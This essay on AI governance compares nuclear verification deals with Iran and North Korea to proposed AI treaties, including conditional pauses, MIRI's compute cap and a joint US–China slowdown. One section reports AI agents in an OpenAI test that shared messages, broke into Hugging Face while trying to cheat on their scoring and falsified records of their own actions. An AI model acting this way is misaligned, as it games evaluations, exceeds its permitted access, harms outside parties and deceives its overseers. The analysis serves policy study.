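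North Korea submitted its declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. The next day it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras, though it gave up little by doing so. Press reports put the declared plutonium at between 30 and 40 kg, while some American estimates ran to 50 kg, a difference large enough for at least one bomb. The declaration left out the number of weapons, and North Korea addressed suspected uranium enrichment only in a separate, vaguer document. It had also supplied about 18,000 pages of operating records, and American laboratories found traces of highly enriched uranium on some of the paper.

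Washington now wanted a written agreement on verification before it took North Korea off the terrorism list. It asked for access to sites beyond Yongbyon and for samples from the reactor and nuclear waste, which could show how much plutonium North Korea had really made. Without samples, it could not verify North Korea's declaration. North Korea objected that nobody had made delisting conditional on such an agreement. The October 2007 text indeed contained no such condition, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice acknowledged that the administration had brought verification forward from a later phase.

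Disablement was the first step North Korea reversed. It stopped the work in August 2008, and in September it had the IAEA remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. The United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October, after what it described as an understanding on sampling, and North Korea resumed disablement within days. In November North Korea denied having agreed to any sampling, and talks in December failed to produce a text. By then North Korea had received roughly three-quarters of the promised fuel aid.

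The agreement collapsed in April 2009. The Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors the next day. Within two weeks it announced that it was reprocessing the spent fuel, and it later said it had finished at the end of August. It tested a second nuclear device in May. Disablement did delay new plutonium production, since the reactor stayed off until 2013. But unloading the fuel rods had also left them in a storage pool, ready for reprocessing once the inspectors were gone.

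In North Korea, inspection ended before restraint did, and the world learned about the reprocessing from North Korea's own announcements. The American concession lasted longest, since the United States did not put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2017.

### Did politics end the deals, or did they avoid the hardest question?

Defenders of the Iran agreement say it worked until the United States withdrew. The Arms Control Association points to the rise in breakout time from a few months to about a year. NTI's *Iran Deal Never Expires* (2018) disputes the charge that the limits would soon lapse, saying that some are permanent and that inspectors would monitor uranium mines and mills until 2041. But the earliest end dates NTI lists are in 2026, and the cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz was to last only ten years.

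Critics thought the deal put the problem off. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected breakout time to shrink sharply as the limits ended, because Iran planned to expand enrichment quickly. Two years into the deal, Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* found that Iran was largely keeping the main limits, though it was pressing against some and occasionally exceeding them. It also found that the promised transparency had not materialised. The United States left before the main limits could expire, so nobody can know whether the Institute's forecast was right.

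For Iran, the evidence favours the defenders of step-for-step bargaining, at least on the sequence itself. The stages from 2013 to 2016 went almost exactly as written, and the small steps protected both sides during that period. But the next large exchange was not due until October 2023, nearly eight years after sanctions relief, so a US president who disliked the deal could leave without forfeiting any imminent Iranian step.

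The critics' reading fits North Korea better. Its bargain began with Yongbyon, an already known site, and left the existing bombs, suspected enrichment and verification until later. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a finished enrichment plant. Faster deliveries or a friendlier administration might have kept Yongbyon closed for longer, but they would not have made North Korea's declaration complete.

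### How uranium differs from chips and software

Counting equipment is the part of nuclear verification that applies best to AI. The IAEA numbered Iran's rotor tubes and monitored the machines that made them, and inspectors could treat AI chips in much the same way. But a few unmonitored months at a chip factory could leave an unknown number of chips uncounted, much as the loss of Iran's production records left a gap in the count of centrifuge parts.

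Past use is harder to check for AI chips than for uranium. Uranium leaves particles that laboratories can find years later, even on sheets of paper. A chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no comparable trace, and its owner can edit or delete the logs. Diluting enriched uranium also means a state must repeat the enrichment to get the material back, but deleting a model achieves nothing if someone has kept a copy.

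Iran needed 17 months to regain most of its lost breakout time because it had to reinstall centrifuges and enrich new uranium. A data centre that has switched from training to inference can switch back the same day. Stored chips would take longer to return to use, and they lose value as newer chips appear, so storing them may be a more lasting sacrifice than storing centrifuges was for Iran.

The IAEA also had decades of experience and a safeguards agreement with Iran dating from 1974, whereas no such inspectorate exists for AI. The United States gave Iran and North Korea sanctions relief, fuel and diplomatic status without limiting its own nuclear arsenal. Most AI bargains would require the leading state to accept limits too and admit inspectors to its sites.

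## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would accept inspection immediately but pause AI development only if a model were found too dangerous. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give every member the same duties, unlike the deals with Iran and North Korea. The bargain depends on the finding of danger, but they don't explain what would happen if governments disputed it.

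### From company promises to a treaty

The conditional part of the treaty began as a proposal for companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for "if-then commitments", in which a developer states in advance what safety measures it will take if tests find a particular dangerous capability. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, and four of its authors worked at Chinese universities.

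Such promises are hard for one company to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By July, many AI leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

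A treaty would bind the rivals too. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one with two compute thresholds. Above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban development. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety.

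The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in the Netherlands, combined the two approaches. Its director, Otto Barten, proposed the conditional treaty in *TIME* in November 2024 and published the longer version with Scholefield and Martin in March 2025. They kept a threshold at which oversight begins but replaced the second threshold with a judgement about risk, so a model too large for a fixed cap such as MIRI's could still go ahead if it seemed safe.

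### What would start at once

Oversight would apply to any model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as training methods improved. Scholefield and colleagues don't suggest a figure, but the international proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have needed an audit under a threshold of 10²⁴ but not under one of 10²⁵. A high threshold would at first cover more of the leading state's models than the trailing state's.

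An institute would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security against theft, and also its governance, meaning how it assesses risks and whether its staff take safety seriously. The precedent is the nuclear industry, where the IAEA visits plants to read documents and interview employees.

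Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and governments would look for undeclared compute by checking customs records, monitoring energy use and conducting inspections. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development stopped. The scope of this pause is unclear. The 2025 paper describes a pause for the model in question, whereas in Barten's *TIME* article each state would halt all potentially unsafe training within its borders. Under the narrower version, an American company could continue training its model while an American competitor had to pause.

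### Why the pause would wait

Barten explained the delay in a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty* (2025). Governments that doubt AI will ever become so dangerous can still sign, because they expect never to have to pause. Barten sympathises with campaigners for an immediate pause but would find it hard to impose one at today's level of capability because of the economic cost. If governments began negotiating only when the danger was plain, however, they might not finish in time. Oversight has to start before the pause, or nobody would know when the condition had been met.

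A conditional request can attract people who would not support a pause today. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Barten went further and said that sceptics have no rational reason to refuse. That is too strong, because a sceptical government would still have to pay for audits and admit inspectors from the first day, and would risk a false alarm.

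The treaty also shares the weakness of other designs that start with disclosure. China would immediately give up much of the secrecy around its data centres, while the United States would make its largest concession later, if at all.

### Who would measure the risk

Each state would mostly judge its own companies, because the most revealing tests need security clearance and deep access to a model, and a government is unlikely to grant either to foreigners. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. They cite joint tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models by the American and British institutes as evidence that public bodies can do this work and share it, but those two governments are close allies. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

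American test results have since become harder to see. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the US institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The results now go through internal government channels, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*. CAISI later helped to publish an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but if CAISI declared an American model safe, Beijing might have no evidence to check.

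Even an open and impartial institute would struggle to tell whether a model was safe. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify that a model is safe, and small changes to a test's wording can alter the results. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He would first identify the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, then design tests to produce it.

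Barten's *TIME* article suggested that a developer could continue if it showed that the risk of losing control of its model was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. By a common statistical rule of thumb, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 independent trials without a failure, and each trial would have to represent a year of real use. No institute could run such a test. It would have to rely on a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer sets out the hazards and the evidence that it has controlled them. Two competent institutes could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

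The treaty is also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause applies if they "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institute. With today's tests, an institute may often be unable to show either that a frontier model poses an unacceptable risk or that it doesn't. The developer would then have to stop under the first reading but could continue under the second, so a leading state would have good reason to insist on the second.

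### If the institutes disagree

Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a voting rule. In the interview, Barten treated the choice between a network of institutes and a central agency as a detail for later discussion, but that choice could determine whether the pause ever happens.

Scholefield and colleagues list seven governments that have an institute, so suppose that seven institutes examine a model. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous, and their errors are independent. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the rule.

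| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One of seven | over 99% | 52% |
| Four of seven | 87% | 0.3% |
| All seven | 8% | almost zero |

A simple majority of the seven institutes looks best by far, but if only the home institute can examine the model fully and the other six rely on its results, all seven votes rest on one measurement. The United States and its allies also run most of the institutes, so China would expect to lose a majority vote. Letting any single institute order a pause would reassure China if it had a seat, but the United States would be giving its main rival the power to stop American training. If the United States and China both had to agree to a pause, each could block one to protect its own companies.

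Miotti and Wasil's draft left disputes to negotiation, and a developer could presumably keep training during the talks. An AI treaty could instead pause every large training run at each audit until the institutes approved its continuation. This would reverse the default, as the Iran deal did for the return of UN sanctions. Disagreement could no longer prevent a pause, but a trailing state could hold up the leader just by withholding its approval.

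### Whether the leader would lose its lead

The leading state would probably reach the trigger first. If its lead were eight months, in the middle of the current range, a three-month pause while the developer fixed a fault in its best model would shrink the lead to five months. An eight-month pause would eliminate it. The trailing state's model would then be equally capable and would also have to pause if the institutes applied the same standard, so the leader would not be overtaken.

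That reasoning relies on the trailing state's institute being as strict as the leader's, even though it would be judging its own country's best model just as that model was about to take the lead. On the other hand, the trailing state might need more than eight months to catch up without new American models to copy.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives, and consider trade and shared benefits the most promising, but they do not say how the leader would be compensated. For example, certified states might refuse to trade AI products with uncertified ones, and sharing the technology might win a leading state more customers abroad. These incentives would help bring in third countries, but they seem small compared with the loss of a lead that Washington regards as a matter of national security. Barten's main argument is that a treaty solves a coordination problem, since each government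 can stop if it knows the other will. This argument works best for two states that reach the danger point together. A leader that got there eight months early would have to stop alone and trust its rival to do the same later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. The treaty proposal predates the incident by 16 months, so applying it here is speculative, and the conclusions below do not come from the proposal.

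The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. METR's report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together show how slowly the evidence spread.

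| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and restarted them | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public |
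| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed unusual activity and traced the attack to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI published their reports | The public |

The agents came mostly from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule requiring tests only before release would have missed that model, whereas the treaty's oversight would have begun during development. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, so it would very probably have exceeded the treaty's threshold.

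The best chance to prevent the break-in came at the restart on 7 July. An institute that knew about the May observations could have refused permission until OpenAI had found out what the agents were doing. But the OpenAI leaders handling the July investigation had not grasped the significance of those observations, so an institute that learned only what they knew would probably have let the tests resume. To do better, it would have needed a rule requiring staff to report any unauthorised internet access directly to it.

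A pause in training would not have been enough either, because the agents were being tested. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and the treaty would make such tests of dangerous capabilities compulsory. An institute would therefore need the power to stop tests as well as training runs, and would have to set rules for containing the models it examined.

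By the time OpenAI traced the attack, a pause could only have affected later work. OpenAI chose to halt some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead, a delay that a government might well accept. The main difference under the treaty would have been that an institute, not the company, decided when it was safe to resume.

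### Would the institutes have agreed to a pause?

An institute that wanted to pause could have pointed to the number of agents involved and to their attempts to deceive. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though only in small trials. An institute that opposed a pause could have cited OpenAI's finding that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Both arguments are reasonable, and an American institute might well prefer the second and a Chinese one the first.

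METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. An institute would need to answer all three questions before it could judge the risk of letting development continue. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even the findings of its narrower investigation appeared more than six weeks after the break-in. If development had to stop during a two-month investigation, the leader would lose a quarter of an eight-month lead before anyone had decided whether a longer pause was justified.

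OpenAI also controlled the evidence. It chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI cooperated well and removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. But the investigators had to return twice, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete, and they could not query the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also admit that some of their judgements while drafting reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. An institute with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

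Washington was not much better placed. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had to urge the administration to open an independent investigation after the break-in. The public learned of the incident because the agents attacked another company, which announced it. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, that incidents confined to a laboratory's own systems can stay hidden. Beijing learned on 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, Beijing might never have found out.

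## MIRI's six-stage path to a cap on training

Under a fixed cap on training, inspectors would count the operations used to train a model, whereas under the conditional treaty governments would have to agree that a particular model is too dangerous. Scher and colleagues prefer a cap because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and by the time a test finds them, the model already exists. Governments would then need to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

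MIRI's researchers acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. One of their appendices therefore sketches how the two governments might work up to a cap in six stages, beginning with disclosure. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The sketch is much shorter than the fifteen articles they drafted for the agreement itself, so not every gap in it is a mistake. But they based the order of the stages on the history of arms control, and negotiators might well start from something similar.

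### Two stages of disclosure

The path opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. They would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Each government would start tracking the chips and AI research in its own country and make "limited declarations" about them, though Scher and colleagues don't suggest how limited these should be.

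Work on ways to verify a later agreement would also begin at this point. MIRI's head argued for an early start in remarks to Canadian members of parliament, saying that governments do not yet have the will to stop frontier development but could build the means to verify and enforce a halt, so that they have the option (transcript on openparliament.ca).

In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials in the two capitals would get secure lines to each other. Once a year, each state would confidentially describe its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, capabilities and hardware. It would also give the locations and capacities of its data centres. It could withhold its algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each state would also notify the other before any training run or deployment above an agreed size.

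This is a fairer exchange than a chip declaration alone, because the notices of training runs would be a bigger concession for the United States than for China. But with an American lead of seven to nine months, China could catch up between yearly reports. The notices would also be incomplete. Beijing might have learned of the training run behind the model that broke into Hugging Face, but not what the model's agents did during tests.

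In these two stages, each government would check the other's disclosures with its own satellites and spies, without inspections. A state that left a data centre out of its first report would later have to either admit the omission or leave the site out of the agreement's full register too, which would be a much more serious lie.

### Negotiating the limits

In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the training cap, chip monitoring and research restrictions, and test ways to check how chips are used. MIRI's *Summary* gives the same order. Scher and colleagues describe this stage as a move to "verified limitations", but the tests they list would only prepare the two states to confirm "future compliance". Under the plan as written, both countries could train models of any size until the fourth stage, when the whole agreement takes effect.

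### The agreement in force

The ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would then take effect. The agreement would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP for further training ("post-training") of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but the 10²³ limit would prevent large modifications.

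A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the 10²⁴ cap would cost around a million dollars, so a run at 10²² would cost roughly $10,000. An American university would need a Chinese inspector's written approval for a run just above that size. The agreement's technical body could exempt some work, such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but either government could veto an exemption.

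States would also have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Each government would register the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

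The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) described an earlier draft with an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The published version leaves most verification to the two countries, on the reasoning that each will want to rely on its own analysis anyway.

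That creates a problem if one of them seems to be cheating. Either state can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council can approve the visit only if both members agree, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The accuser could still use its own intelligence services, informers and sanctions, and the draft permits sabotage or military action as a last resort. Two states that distrust each other need more intermediate steps between a complaint and an attack.

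### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. Their schedule counts from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Useful ways of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians, inspections |
| 100 | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, payments to owners who hand chips over |
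| 16 | Year 2 | Payments to owners, undercover operations, monitoring of the black market |

The largest clusters come first mainly because they could break the cap fastest. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the cap and 100 would need about 117, so each group's registration deadline falls just before its smallest clusters could finish a banned run. The schedule is looser for bigger clusters in the same group. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could reach the cap in about 31 hours but has until day 10 to register. Governments should be tracking clusters of that size before the agreement starts, which narrows the gap.

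Large clusters are also the easiest to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw at least seven megawatts. Satellites can usually spot a site of that size by its substations and waste heat. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy power use could disguise a data centre. Relatively few sites hold the vast majority of AI chips, so registering those sites would cover most of the world's AI computing power within days.

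A search may never find all of the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues think clusters below 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find, and MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. Many chips could also be missing, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low figure exceeds the estimated capacity of Horinger, and an official Chinese search would have to trace those chips without complete sales records.

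The draft's deadlines for registering clusters do not quite match. Under one article, states have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but under the schedule they have until year 2. Most likely, owners should have reported all their clusters by about day 100, and the remaining time is for finding those that nobody reported. But a government that was still searching honestly on day 121 would already be in breach, and its rival might take the missing clusters as evidence of cheating.

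Advance warning is a more serious problem. Scher pointed out that a government expecting a round-up of chips in a year might build a secret data centre first. The six-stage path would give both governments far more than a year's warning, because they would spend the third stage negotiating the register they might want to evade. Each state would count its own chips and could leave out any it planned to hide, so early tracking would help only if each could check the other's numbers.

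### What the trailing state receives, and when

In the first two stages, China would receive American disclosures, notice of American training runs and a promise about cyberattacks, but no chips or relief from export controls. American companies could keep training larger models during these stages. Scher and colleagues mention "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without building everything themselves, but give no details.

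MIRI's recommendations for governments in the meantime include mapping chip-smuggling routes, coordinating controls on AI hardware, and keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries. China's list of data centres would be useful for enforcing those controls, so a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should supply it.

The material reward would come in the fourth stage, when sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. China could then expect to buy American chips for running existing models. Sales of chip-making machines would have no such presumption, and the United States could veto any of them.

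Members would also have to restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Because Huawei produces so much less compute than Nvidia, this rule could make China's disadvantage in hardware permanent. The draft does not settle whether the restriction would cover a Chinese factory trying only to match an existing Taiwanese process. If it would, Salib and Goldstein's warning that China will not accept permanent second place would apply even more to chips than to models.

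Some chip sales could come earlier. The United States could allow a shipment for each yearly disclosure and withhold it if the disclosure proved false. China would then gain something from its first step, but the United States would be supplying a rival that had not yet accepted any limit.

### When a stage is finished

The six-stage path has no list of physical tasks like the one Iran had to complete, with inspectors checking every item, before it received sanctions relief. Much of the first stage consists of starting activities such as monitoring, research and "initial conversations". Two governments could begin all of them in a month or still be working on them ten years later. Nobody is responsible for declaring a stage complete, and there is no penalty for stalling.

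The third stage has the clearest test, because the two states try out ways of checking chip use. Presumably they would not bring the cap into force until those methods worked, but Scher and colleagues don't propose a standard for judging that. Negotiators could set one, and could set standards for the earlier stages as well. For example, the second stage might end only when each state had declared all its sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and the other's intelligence services had found no unexplained site of that size.

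The path also spreads disclosure over several years but imposes the cap all at once. On the day the agreement takes effect, the largest permitted training run drops from unlimited to 10²⁴ FLOP. Both states would stop larger runs at the same time, so neither would have to trust the other to follow later. But a leading state that changed its mind could withdraw just before that day and keep everything it had learned about its rival's data centres. A cap that started at the size of the largest existing run and came down in steps would let both governments test the agreement while giving up less.

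Slow progress would weaken the cap as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. By MIRI's count, only about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the fall might be as fast as 60-fold a year for capabilities that some model has already reached. One year at that rate would weaken the cap more than three years at the older estimate.

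The agreement's technical body could lower the cap to compensate, unless either government vetoed the change. If progress were threefold each year, the cap would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years to stay as strict. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about four weeks, so the limit on unregistered clusters would have to drop too. But MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

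In November 2025 the team imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years, which seems optimistic. START I, a nuclear treaty that Scher and colleagues use as a precedent, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

Even the original cap may be too high. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. One H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and the commenter concluded that governments should not rely on a limit they could never enforce. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need and that its cap is a gamble. It hopes that restricting research will keep the amount needed from falling, but Scher considers verification of those restrictions one of the plan's weak points.

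### Giving up the American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This may overstate the loss, since American companies would keep their better models and the restrictions on chip research would help preserve the American hardware advantage. The United States would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead through larger training runs.

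They answer the objection by arguing that racing is more dangerous. Scher said that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill everyone, including them. In their report, he and his colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop.

This will not persuade an official who expects American companies to keep control of their models and sees China as the greater danger. To people who doubt that AI will escape control, Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse. Those are real benefits, but a government could pursue most of them through measures that require it to give up less.

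Another version of the objection is that a third country would overtake both powers if they stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take a couple of years without global enforcement. MIRI replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost the entire supply of advanced chips. Countries outside it could not replace chips that wore out, and members could refuse to import those countries' AI services. Countries that joined would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters.

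The reply is convincing as long as frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips. MIRI admits that research outside the coalition could eventually make the chips matter less, though it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

### The way out

In the fifth stage, governments would use the time gained to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. These include alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. In the sixth stage, the world would apply the solutions and build superintelligence.

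Scher and colleagues are more specific about leaving the cap than about completing either of the first two stages, though critics who would rather slow AI development than halt it object that the agreement has no exit. The possible conditions for leaving are a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a single development project under global monitoring. The Council would also hold a review every three years. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last for decades. They think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

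The critics also argue that the halt would slow the alignment research needed to end it. A cap would deprive researchers of more capable models to experiment on, and of the help those models could give with the research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems able to do alignment research might not be good enough to solve the hardest problems, and that nobody could be sure of controlling them. Researchers could still study today's frontier models, and the agreement allows exemptions for safety tests. Which side is right depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models. If they can learn very little, they could not make good use of the extra time a halt would give them.

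Even if the research succeeded, the United States and China would both have to consent before the restrictions ended. A trailing state that still had fewer chips would have good reason to refuse, since lifting the cap would restart a race it expected to lose. The leader could withdraw without its rival's consent, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

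## The joint slowdown proposed in AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China keep making AI more capable, but slowly and together, whereas MIRI would hold training at a fixed cap, perhaps for decades. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its new scenario runs year by year to 2040 and sets out what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

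In AI 2040: Plan A, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. AI is then about a year away from taking over AI research. After that, AI systems could improve their successors faster and faster, which the scenario calls an intelligence explosion. The deal would ban this. It would also make companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and allow the United States and China to destroy each other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

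The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario also has shorter branches in which the talks fail because the US won't let China check American compliance.

### From chip factories to "whitesites"

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would begin by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. Both governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors.

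Alexander thinks this would be easy because something like it already exists. But the existing rules are American controls aimed at China, and smugglers have already got many chips past them. Under Plan A, Chinese inspectors would check the factories that make Nvidia's chips and American inspectors would check SMIC, which is a much bigger step than tightening the present rules.

The governments would then look for the chips already in use, using methods much like MIRI's. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

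Kokotajlo worries that even Beijing may not know where smuggled chips are. China could want a deal, declare every chip it knew about, and still fail to convince Washington that the missing ones weren't in a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them, because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling and make it harder to count chips later.

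Next, owners would move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could visit and where monitoring equipment would record how the chips were used. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have the new system working in six to 18 months. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more, or an extra $10–100 million for a $10 billion site.

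The delay could cost far more than the equipment. Kokotajlo points out that governments could start today by sending people to check by touch that the chips are cold. That needs no new technology, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime, and the United States would lose more because it has more of them. In the scenario, the governments have prepared some equipment in advance, so they only have to stop training. The pause lasts about six months in 2029, while engineers convert existing data centres to inference and build new ones for training.

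### What a hidden project could do with the rest

If inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, they miss 1.5%, and how many chips that is depends heavily on whether the percentage refers to the world's chips or only China's. Alexander applies the figure first to all existing chips and later to China's alone. The scenario's own analysis of hidden projects uses the world total. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, the upper figure would be 14% of China's total.

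The absolute numbers are also large. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% of that would be 3 million, or 37 times the estimated capacity of Horinger today. One branch follows a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric power station, still about six times Horinger's estimated capacity.

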